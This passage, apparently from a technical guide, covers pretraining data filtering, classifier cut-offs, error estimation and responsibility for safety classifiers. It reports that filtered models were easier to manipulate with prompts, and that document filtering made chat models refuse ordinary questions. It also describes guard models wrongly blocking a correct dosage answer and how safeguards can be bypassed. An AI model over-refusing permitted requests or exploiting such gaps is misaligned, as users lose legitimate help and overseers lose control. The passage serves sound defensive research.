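Dangerous text is rare in a web corpus, so most of what a cautious filter removes is harmless, as with Filters A and B. But a single mistake matters less than it does with a guard. Losing one page on vaccines does little damage when thousands of others contain the same facts, and one missed page on weapons may teach the model very little. The damage comes from many mistakes on the same subject, so developers judge a filter mainly by testing what the trained model knows.

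### Anthropic's comparison of cut-offs

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to prevent Anthropic's models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered harmless chemistry and biology questions, and a version trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons.

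Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, classified these documents best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model scored every document.

The researchers then removed the documents above various cut-offs, trained models from scratch on the rest, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models in a pair were trained on the same number of documents. Otherwise the filtered model might have done worse because it had less training data.

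At a cut-off of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the accuracy above 25%, which a model would get by guessing among four answers:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The fall is only 8.6% of the original accuracy. Subtracting the chance level is reasonable, since random guessing would score about 25%. If each model had learned the answers to some questions and chose at random on the rest, filtering reduced the share of answers learned from 11.6% to 7.7%. The unfiltered model had learned few of the answers, and the filtered one still learned two thirds as many. Each accuracy also has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction in the share learned could easily be 28% or 39%.

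Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in the harmless abilities they tested, which included prose, code and science. They apparently chose the cut-off of 0.939 after seeing these results for several cut-offs, which probably makes the trade-off look slightly better than it is. Other developers can't use this number as a guide, because it is specific to one classifier, and the researchers don't report what share of the corpus it removed.

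They also tried a two-step filter that combined the small model with Sonnet. It did worse than the small model alone, and accuracy on the weapons questions was slightly higher than with no filtering. They tentatively suggest this happened because real documents differ from synthetic ones, and because a prompt may capture a subtle definition of harm less well than labelled examples do.

The synthetic test also favoured Sonnet, because versions of Sonnet had written every document in it. The documents were all answers to exam questions, while a web corpus contains forum posts, patents and laboratory manuals. The researchers used Sonnet only as a second step, so it might still be a good filter by itself. If that step rechecked only documents the small model had flagged, it could only return some of them to the corpus. Developers can compare classifiers more reliably by labelling a sample of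 the corpus they plan to filter.

### Removing too much on purpose

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make open-weight models safer by removing from the pretraining data biology research that could bear on weapons. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, disable its safeguards and train it further, they preferred removing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

A language model extracted the 6,178 terms in their word list from papers on the subject. The list included "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", and any two listed terms were enough to flag a document. On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. More than a third of the test set were target documents, so the harmless share of flagged documents was probably much higher in the actual corpus.

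The strong filter used only this list. The weaker one also used a classifier, with a cut-off of 0.0105, to recheck flagged documents in the final stage of pretraining, which contained more scientific text. In the main stage, both filters removed 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million.

If the classifier's scores were calibrated, a cut-off of 0.0105 would imply that missing a target document is about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues don't mention such a ratio. They report that the cut-off removed about 5% of the final-stage data, so they may have chosen it based on how much it removed.

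They also made a version with a cut-off of 0.5 in both stages, which removed only 0.94% of documents in the main stage and 2.02% in the final one. So, by the classifier's scores, only about one in nine of the documents that the word list removed from the main stage was more likely than not to be a target.

Long documents were at greater risk of being flagged because the classifier read them in pieces and flagged the whole document if any piece exceeded the cut-off. The two-term rule doesn't account for length either. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, avoids this problem in its profanity filter by removing a document only if the share of profane terms exceeds 0.005, or about one word in 200.

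The table gives the results for the two filters. Guessing would produce 25% on both biology tests.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-stage documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Target biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Target biology, each answer scored separately | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

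The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 WMDP questions that three other language models answered correctly without seeing the question. In the other biology test, the model never sees the four answers together, so it can't compare them for clues.

With the same correction for guessing that Anthropic used, the strong filter reduced multiple-choice knowledge by 42% and the weaker one by 50%. On the other test, the strong filter reduced the model to chance accuracy and the weaker one reduced its knowledge by 84%. The strong filter therefore gained little by removing almost twice as many final-stage documents. The differences between the filters are small enough to be partly luck, since each accuracy has a sampling error of more than one percentage point.

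The researchers also trained a model with the classifier in both stages. That model scored 35.25% and 25.74% on the biology tests and 57.37% on the general tests. This suggests the word list alone was stricter than it needed to be.

Filtering held up much better than safeguards added after training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of target biology, over ten times as much as the alternatives. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a search tool could supply what the filter had removed.

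### Removing words instead of documents

An article on vegetable growing might contain two sentences about treating food poisoning. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge has to either remove the whole article or keep the two sentences. Keeping them carries some risk, because models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

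Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

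Medical tokens were filtered in two ways. One method replaced each token with a placeholder. The other left the token visible as context but didn't train the model to predict it.

To compare removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, the researchers set cut-offs that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each cut-off. They then measured how well each model predicted medical and biological text. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced biological ability less than removing documents did.

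The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters and used the cut-offs that gave the best F1 score. After token removal, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. After document removal, the fraction was about 1/30. The document classifier produced the worse filter despite its higher F1 score (0.94 compared with 0.89). The two scores measure different tasks, so a developer can't use them to choose between the methods.

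Token filtering doesn't require labels for every token. The researchers also trained a classifier by giving each token the label of its whole document, and the resulting filter was only marginally worse.

Filtering became more effective as models grew, but the largest model the researchers tested had 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

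### Lowering the cut-off for a weak classifier

When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

They suggest making up for a weak classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all the target text. Suppose it can catch 99% of medical text only by also removing half of everything else. The filtered corpus then contains 1% of the medical text and half of the rest. A large enough model could still learn most other subjects from that half, but the remaining medical text would be too sparse for it to learn much medicine.

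The experiment partly supports this. As models grew, stricter filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but they also made models worse at predicting non-medical text. A developer has to accept that loss or pay for a larger model to offset it. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find may be unable to replace what it removes.

However, the researchers varied the cut-off of their best classifier. A weak classifier may give whole types of text that it never saw in training, such as patents or foreign-language manuals, scores so low that no practical cut-off would catch them.

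### Whether filtering weakens refusal training

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to have seen bad text to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that removed toxic and other harmful text, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues (not the PluriHarms team). After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford cite a similar result from Longpre and colleagues, and mention evidence that models that have seen less toxic text are worse at recognising it.

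O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini's models. The one trained on filtered data was slightly more resistant to further training on harmful examples, but much more vulnerable to prompts that contained such examples.

The researchers reply that toxicity differs from technical knowledge. A model can write an insult with ordinary words it learned from harmless text, so removing insults from the data doesn't remove the ability. Making a virus more infectious takes precise facts that appear in few documents. A model that never learned those facts can't supply them, even if a user gets it to comply. The researchers present this as speculation, and they can't use their own biology models to test whether filtering weakens refusal training, because those models had no chat training.

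Rathi and Radford trained their filtered chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with medical tokens replaced refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, but hardly any more ordinary ones. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than recognising toxicity.

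The document filter also removed medical knowledge, but the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Limiting the objection to toxicity is therefore too simple. This matters because Anthropic and O'Brien et al. both removed whole documents.

Even token filtering made it harder for models to distinguish subjects within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer who filtered out virology might find it hard to train the model to refuse questions about spreading a virus while answering questions about vaccines.

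Developers have the strongest reason to filter out detailed technical knowledge that most users never need. They have more reason to keep some toxic text and teach the model how to respond to it, because a stricter filter for toxic text may make the finished model less safe.

### What over-removal takes away

O'Brien and colleagues sampled what they had removed and concluded that their false positive rates were probably high. The samples included a review of whether microbes contribute to Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and a news report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant. Most of the posts removed from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also seemed harmless.

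The labelling rule may explain some of these mistakes. A language model labelled part of the classifier's training data, with instructions to mark borderline text as a target and to lean towards doing the same with technical text about Covid. The classifier learned from those cautious labels, and the researchers then gave it a very low cut-off, which made the filter even more cautious.

General tests can easily miss the loss. MMLU, one of the four tests in the average above, covers 57 subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues count only four of them as biology. A model could lose most of its knowledge of virology with little change in its average score. The researchers also tested school and college biology separately, but textbook questions are a poor measure of a model's knowledge of recent hepatitis research.

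Removing too much data can cause harm as well as make a model less useful, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, one answered that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. They had removed medical data on purpose, but a filter that removed it by accident could have the same effect.

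Some filters also remove text about certain groups at higher rates. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* tested two word lists and two classifiers on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. The effect on a group therefore depends heavily on which filter a developer uses. The figures for regions are less certain because a region needed only 50 sentences to be included in the analysis.

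Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. That share may be different for the whole corpus, because the sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on.

These results concern text about a group. For text written by a group's members, the audit cites Dodge and colleagues (2021), who found that word lists of this kind remove non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers. The loss can spread if a developer publishes a filtered corpus, because, as *Position* points out, filtering public data can influence other models without their developers' knowledge.

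Developers can check for over-removal before they pay for another training run. To choose between two cut-offs, they only need to read documents that score between them, because the choice affects no others. In the final stage of O'Brien and colleagues' corpus, about 2.6 million documents scored between 0.0105 and 0.5. If nearly all of a random sample of 300 were like the oil report and the hepatitis study, the higher cut-off would probably be better.

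### Alternatives to a single cut-off

Some developers remove a whole category instead of scoring each item. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a genome model trained without any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. This avoids arguments about borderline cases but also removes many harmless viruses. Removing a category is practical for genomes because a record normally identifies the organism, whereas a web page has no such label.

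A developer can also keep dangerous text and mark it. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), the model learns to give dangerous answers only after a special marker, which the developer's software controls, and to refuse otherwise. The knowledge stays available for legitimate work, but anyone who gets around the marker can use it too. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern about an older method that marks training text by quality. Marking is therefore a poor choice for open-weight models, whose users control the software.

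Developers who want more protection than filtering provides can train against the unwanted text during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did this with medical text in a one-billion-parameter model. Restoring the model's ability to predict such text then took over 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone. Labelling mistakes are more serious with this method, because knowledge of wrongly labelled science would also be harder to restore.

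A developer that keeps its model's weights private can offer the public a filtered model and give vetted researchers a version trained on the removed scientific text. Rathi and Radford think the developer could add this text later at reasonable cost, without training the second model from scratch. The developer could then filter the public model's data more strictly, because the researchers who most need the removed text would still have a model trained on it.

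## Testing a threshold and revising it

A deployed classifier judges items that nobody has labelled, so the developer has to estimate its errors from samples. The developer can review flagged items to estimate how many flags are wrong, but has to review items the classifier let through to estimate how much harm it missed.

### Measuring both errors

Suppose a classifier flags 20,000 items in a month and retains 10 million. Reviewers read 300 randomly chosen flagged items and find that 210 are harmful. Precision is about 70%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The classifier has caught about 14,000 harmful items and flagged about 6,000 harmless ones, so its false positive rate is 0.06%.

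To estimate recall, reviewers also have to read retained items, and nearly all of these will be harmless. Suppose they read 3,000 at random and find no harm. If a share *p* of the retained items were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, but no more than that. (When a sample contains no harmful items, dividing 3 by the number reviewed gives this limit.)

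In ten million retained items, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 missed harmful items. Recall could then be as low as 14,000 out of 24,000, or 58%, even though the reviewers found no misses. To lower the upper limit to 1,000 missed items, reviewers would have to check 30,000 items and find none harmful.

These figures hold only if reviewers make no mistakes. If they overlook one harmful item in five, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Wrongly marking harmless items as harmful matters much more. Reviewers who did this to 1% of harmless items would report about 30 misses in the sample of 3,000, which would scale up to 100,000 for the whole month. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

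### Sampling just below the cut-off

Missed harm is often more common among items that score just below the cut-off, so reviewing more of those items finds more of it. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and 200,000 of the retained items score between 0.3 and 0.5. The developer reviews 1,000 of these and 3,000 of the rest:

| Score | Retained items | Reviewed | Harmful items found | Estimated harmful items |
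|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Below 0.3 | 9,800,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 to 9,800 |

A random sample of 4,000 items from all ten million would include only about 80 from the upper band, and one or two of those would be harmful. With 20 harmful examples, the developer can estimate how many harmful items the classifier misses in the band and see what kinds of harm they involve.

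The developer has to scale up each band separately, as the table does. Treating the reviews as a single sample would give 20 harmful items in 4,000, or 0.5%, and an estimate of 50,000 misses in total.

The same reviews help decide whether to move the cut-off. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch about 4,000 more harmful items and flag 196,000 more harmless ones, so it makes sense only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false positive.

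Reviewing only the upper band would miss some errors, because classifiers can also be confidently wrong. In *Safety-Flag*, six general-purpose models misjudged 26% of items on average, and 15% of the half they were most confident about. About 29% of their errors were therefore in that half, which a reviewer checking only doubtful items would have skipped. A different classifier can help find such errors. Items that it flags but the first classifier passed can form a third group for review, scaled up in the same way.

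### Cut-offs on a different dataset

A cut-off that produces few false positives on test data may produce many more in use. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the cut-offs of seven classifiers so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The same cut-offs flagged 2.0–3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. In a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, that increase would mean 20,000 to 36,000 wrong flags a day instead of 10,000.

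In the other direction, cut-offs that flagged 1% of LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2–0.5% of WildChat prompts. A developer who moved a cut-off from LMSYS to WildChat would have fewer false positives than planned, but would probably also catch less harm.

Anthropic's classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged a smaller share of prompts in production than in testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts. In production, one system refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%. The systems guarded different Claude models, whose users may have made different kinds of requests, so the difference between the two rates may not come from the classifiers.

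A developer can check for this problem without labelling anything. When harm is rare, a classifier's false positive rate can't be much higher than the share of all traffic it flags. If the target is a false positive rate of 1% and the classifier flags 0.3% of real traffic, it is almost certainly meeting the target. If it flags 3%, somebody has to read a sample of the flags to find out why.

### Cut-offs in other languages

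*SEA-SafeguardBench* includes a set of 600 prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Annotators corrected machine translations of the same prompts, so differences between languages mostly reflect how well a classifier handles each language. The table shows some of the results. The share of harmful prompts flagged is calculated from the published F1 scores and false positive rates. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on any one cut-off.

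| Classifier | Language | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | English | 70% | 9.2% | 0.926 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Tamil | 76% | 45.4% | 0.762 |
| OpenAI Moderation | English | 54% | 5.2% | 0.880 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Vietnamese | 41% | 3.2% | 0.856 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Burmese | 0% | 0% | 0.583 |

OpenAI's moderation classifier ranks prompts by harmfulness nearly as well in Vietnamese as in English, but it flags fewer of both the harmful and the harmless prompts in Vietnamese. Its scores are probably just lower in Vietnamese, and a lower cut-off for that language would correct most of the difference.

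No cut-off would help in Burmese. About 58% of the prompts are harmful, so random scores would give an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.58, which is what the classifier achieved. The developer needs either to use another classifier for Burmese or to translate the prompts first and test whether that works.

Llama Guard 4 has both problems in Tamil. It flags nearly half of the harmless prompts. A higher cut-off would reduce that number, but because the area is smaller, it would also miss more harmful prompts than in English.

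Classifiers in the benchmark also did far worse on prompts that require knowledge of local taboos, even when those prompts were in English. Their average area under the curve was 36 points lower, on a scale of 100, than for the general prompts in the table. Part of this drop comes from the measure, because precision falls when fewer items are harmful. More than half of the general prompts were harmful, compared with fewer than one in 20 of the taboo prompts about Myanmar. A developer who compares results across languages or topics should therefore use sets with the same share of harmful prompts, or compare recall and false positive rates.

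### Cut-offs in specialist domains

A classifier can miss harm that is expressed in specialist language. Choi and colleagues built a test for finance, medicine and law that includes a question about how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the question is a request for help with misleading people about that risk.

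| Classifier | Average F1 on six general tests | F1 on the specialist test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 68.4 | 17.3 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.4 |

These scores are for prompts. WildGuard shows that a general classifier can handle specialist prompts, but it did less well on medical replies, with an F1 of 62.8 compared with 82.4 for financial replies and 83.1 for legal ones. A developer of a medical assistant who looked only at its overall score of 77.4 for replies would miss this.

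F1 alone can't show whether ShieldGemma failed to recognise the harm or gave it scores just below the cut-off. The second is possible, since ShieldGemma's best cut-off in *SEA-SafeguardBench* was about 0.1. The results for medicine and law are also less certain than those for finance, because people with banking experience checked only the financial labels and three language models supplied the rest. Choi and colleagues nevertheless describe the whole test as annotated by experts.

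### What Anthropic measured in service

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples that a language model writes according to a list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A first prototype refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

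An increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations in 5,000. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals. If the true increase were 0.38 points, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more each day.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a newer version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which the classifier's verdicts don't affect users. The classifier flagged 0.05% of queries.

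Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of this work, compares two different measures when it reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is an increase over a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, including any harmful ones. In a closer comparison from the paper itself, a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the newer one refused about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused less than either, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These systems guarded different models, so even this comparison is rough.

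The 0.05% is still useful as a rough upper limit on the false positive rate, which can't be much higher than the share of traffic flagged. It doesn't give the system's precision. At that rate the system would flag 5,000 of ten million queries, but neither publication reports how many of the flags were correct.

The rate may also be much higher for scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that one part of the system, tested by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. If half of all flags were on the 1% of queries that are about laboratory science, the system would refuse 2.5% of those queries.

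### A cheap first stage before a stricter second one

The newer system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activity as input. It takes almost no compute to run, so it can check every exchange. In the shadow deployment, it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a larger classifier. Of ten million queries, about 550,000 would reach the second stage and the system would refuse 5,000. If the first stage refused everything it flagged, the system would refuse 110 times as many.

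The first stage can have a low cut-off because its false positives only use some extra computation. In an earlier version of the design, Cunningham and colleagues set the first cut-off for high recall, so that it would flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests. They set the second to keep false positives low, flagging no more than 0.1% of WildChat prompts.

Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. The first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% and 1%, respectively.

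| System | Harmful exchanges refused | Harmless exchanges refused |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 98 | 50,000 |
| Second stage alone | 95 | 10,000 |
| Both stages, with independent errors | 93 | 500 |
| Both stages, if the second wrongly flags 10% of the harmless exchanges it receives | 93 | 5,000 |

False positives fall because the system refuses a harmless exchange only if both classifiers wrongly flag it. Running both on every exchange and requiring them to agree would give the same result but take more compute. The less the classifiers' mistakes overlap, the further false positives fall. The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because both classifiers are likely to flag a harmless question about nerve agents.

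Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes the probe a good choice to combine with a separate classifier. The second stage reuses the probe's score, weighting it at 0.55 and the larger classifier's score at 0.45.

The second stage can't catch harmful exchanges that the first stage doesn't flag. To measure missed harm, a developer therefore has to sample both the exchanges that the first stage didn't flag and those that the second stage released. It makes sense to sample the released exchanges heavily, since the first stage has already flagged them.

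### When to revise a threshold

A developer should reconsider the threshold when it adds a language, product or group of users, or changes the classifier or the model behind it. A change in the law or in company policy may require a new labelling rule. Several similar complaints are also a good reason to review the threshold, even if the overall rates seem normal.

A sudden change in the number of flags is the easiest warning sign to spot, but it has more than one possible cause. Suppose a classifier that flagged 20,000 items in one month flags 40,000 in the next. If precision is still 70%, the classifier is catching twice as many harmful items and may be working well. If precision has dropped to 35%, it is still catching 14,000 harmful items, and the additional flags are all false positives. Reviewing another 300 flagged items would distinguish these cases.

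A developer that chooses the trigger values in advance, such as precision below 60% in two consecutive months, will be less tempted to explain away bad results. Requiring two months also keeps the developer from moving the cut-off because of sampling error in a single month.

Before a new cut-off takes effect, the developer can run it alongside the old one without acting on its results. Reviewers then need to read only a sample of the items that the two cut-offs classify differently.

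### Relabelling old data after a rule change

Suppose the labelling rule for medicines used to count every mention of a dangerous dose as harmful, and the developer now exempts dose limits printed on a packet. Some of the old labels are then wrong, even though the annotators followed the rule they had.

Raising the cut-off can't fix this. It would release some packet limits, but also other items with similar scores, some of them still harmful. The classifier has to learn the exemption from corrected labels. If the classifier is a model that reads a written policy, the developer can edit the policy instead, but still needs corrected labels to test the change.

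The developer rarely has to relabel everything. An exemption can only change labels from harmful to harmless, so items already labelled harmless can keep their labels. If the rule becomes broader, only the harmless items need checking. In a dataset of 100,000 exchanges, 40,000 might be labelled harmful, including 3,000 about medicines. People can relabel the 3,000 and then check a random 300 of the other 37,000 harmful exchanges, in case some medical ones are in the wrong category. If none of the 300 should change, at most about 1% of that group, or 370 exchanges, still has an outdated label.

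For a more complicated change, a model annotator can label the old data under both versions of the rule. People then review the items whose labels differ and a random sample of the rest.

Each label should be stored with the version of the rule that produced it, and old labels should be kept next to new ones. Otherwise the developer may mistake a change in the rule for a change in the classifier. If 45 of the 210 harmful items in the sample of flags were packet limits, precision would fall from 70% to 55% on the day the exemption took effect, even though the classifier flagged the same items.

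### Keeping the test set separate

A developer who tries many versions of a classifier on one test set and keeps the best will overestimate how good it is. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 90%, and the test set contains 200 harmful items. Each measured recall will typically be off by about 2 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to have a recall of about 94% by luck. Versions tested on the same items tend to share errors, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with each version tried.

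Cunningham and colleagues took this risk when they combined pairs of classifiers. They chose each pair's weights to minimise misses on the test set, then compared the pairs on that same set. Choosing the weights this way probably made little difference for the pair that combined the probe with the larger classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

A developer should choose the cut-off using one set of labelled items and run the final test on a different set. Near-copies of the same text should not appear in both sets. Choi and colleagues used an automated measure of text similarity to remove items that were too similar to others in their dataset, and a developer can do the same before dividing the data.

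Each month, the developer can test the current threshold on a new random sample of live traffic before adding that sample to the data used for training and choosing cut-offs. The developer can then test the revised threshold on the next month's sample, which played no part in the revision. A small fixed test set is also worth keeping. If results get worse on the new samples but not on the fixed set, the probable cause is a change in the traffic rather than in the classifier.

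## Recording the decision and assigning responsibility

A father asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much liquid paracetamol he can give his three-year-old. The model answers correctly, but a guard model blocks the reply. The policy team had exempted doses printed on a packet, most annotators had marked similar replies harmless, and the engineer's cut-off met the agreed limit on false positives. Everybody did their job reasonably well and nobody decided to block this reply, but the father can still fairly expect somebody at the company to take responsibility for blocking it.

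### Who decides what

The table shows a typical division of the work.

| Party | Decides | Knows | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy team | The wording of the labelling rule | The law, company policy and past complaints, but few of the actual items | The rule |
| Vendor | Whom to hire, what to pay them and how long they get per item | Annotators' speed and agreement, but not always what the labels are for | Staffing, training and pace |
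| Annotators | The label on each item | The text, and which parts of the rule are hard to apply | Their own labels |
| Engineers | The aggregation rule and the cut-off score | Error rates measured against the labels, but not whether the labels are right | Both settings, often within a day |
| Executive | Whether to release | A summary of the results | The release date, the budget and any earlier decision |
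| Outside developer | Whether to reuse a dataset or guard model | Its own users, and whatever the original developer published | The cut-off or mode, but the labels only by relabelling |

People tend to fix a problem with whatever they control. Suppose an engineer notices that many false positives are replies about children's doses. The cause is a vague sentence in the labelling rule, which she can't edit, so she raises the cut-off. This lets through the replies about children's doses, along with some harmful replies with similar scores. A vendor whose contract rewards agreement may be similarly tempted to raise it by training annotators to mark every doubtful item harmful.

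A larger company needs a set route for reporting confusing cases, and one person who can change any step. Both matter less in a small team. During the InstructGPT project, the researchers answered annotators' questions themselves, so whoever heard about a confusing case could also rewrite the rule.

Outside developers are the furthest from the original decisions. Oesterling and colleagues describe BeaverTails and WildGuardMix as providing only safe and unsafe labels "without detailed annotation guidelines". That is wrong for BeaverTails, whose creators published instructions with worked examples. If annotation specialists can overlook those instructions, so can a developer who just wants training data, and that developer probably never finds out what threshold was used to label it.

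### Control without responsibility

Coyne uses "misattribution" to mean a public account of an annotation process that doesn't match how the process works. He warns that it can lead to "responsibility laundering", a term adapted from "agency laundering" in work by the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. If a developer really defers to annotators as experts or as representatives of the public, it has grounds for not overruling them, and they take on some of the responsibility. If it only claims to defer, it appears less responsible while keeping its control.

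Suppose a company asks a representative panel of 200 people whether its model should tell mild jokes about national stereotypes. They vote 120 to 80 in favour, and the company announces that the public has set the rule. But nobody adjusts the classifier, which still blocks 90% of such jokes. The model would have behaved the same way if the panel had voted no. We can check any claim that annotators made a decision by working out what would have happened if they had answered differently.

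Coyne's reason for leaving responsibility with the developer is that somebody should be answerable when a model does harm. If annotators share responsibility, there may be a "responsibility gap" in which nobody has enough of it to be held to account. He says only that avoiding this gap "may in fact be desirable", and he weighs it against the worry that letting a few designers decide for everyone is elitist and paternalistic.

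There is a strong case for sharing a decision that affects many people and has no correct answer, but that isn't a reason to share the blame as well. Annotators can't see the cut-off, test the trained model or withdraw it from sale, so blaming them for a harmful reply is unfair and does nothing to prevent the next one. The same is true of panel members, who answer one question and have no further role.

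However, a developer that takes all the blame for a panel's decision will want a veto, and a panel that can be vetoed is only giving advice. The best arrangement is probably for the developer to say beforehand which questions the panel's vote will settle, and to publish its reasons if it ever overrides a vote. The developer would still be accountable for the results, because it chose to delegate the question and it runs the system that implements the vote. Coyne's argument is therefore a good reason to keep accountability with the developer, but a weak reason to keep every decision there.

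Assigning responsibility is simpler when the annotator is a model. The developer chooses both the model and the labeling rule, so the developer alone is responsible for the labels.

### Annotators' pay, exposure and say in the rule

Annotators' working conditions also limit how much responsibility they can fairly bear. Billy Perrigo's 2023 TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, described how OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label text about sexual abuse, violence and hate so that it could train a classifier to detect such text. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and Sama's annotators in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

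Annotators told TIME that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some over 1,000 words long. Sama put the number at 70. An annotator has nearly eight minutes per passage at 70 passages, but just over two at 250, which is less than most people need to read 1,000 words. The difference matters for label quality as well as for the workers, because annotators can't judge a borderline passage they don't have time to finish. One man described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage, and annotators said sessions with counsellors were rare and didn't help.

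Pay is higher in the United States, but annotators there may have no more say in the thresholds they apply. Varsha Bansal's 2025 report for the Guardian, *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, covered people who rate Google's models through the contractor GlobalLogic, where pay started at $16 an hour. One rater said the model was not allowed to produce racial slurs at all until February 2025, when new guidelines let it repeat a slur the user had typed. Google said its policy on generating hate speech had not changed. If the rater was right, a reply that counted as a violation in January was acceptable in March, and raters had to apply the new threshold whether or not they agreed with it.

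Both reports rely partly on workers' own accounts, and neither shows how common these conditions are. They do show why annotators need a way to object to a rule without being penalized, in addition to a chat channel for asking what it means. If the vendor drops people whose labels differ from the majority, an annotator who thinks a rule is wrong is safest staying quiet. A developer that wants to hear objections can let annotators attach an objection to a label, exclude those items from their agreement scores, and have whoever is responsible for the rule reply in writing.

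### What EU law requires developers to document

The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider, the company that puts a model on the market, regardless of who labelled the data. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content.

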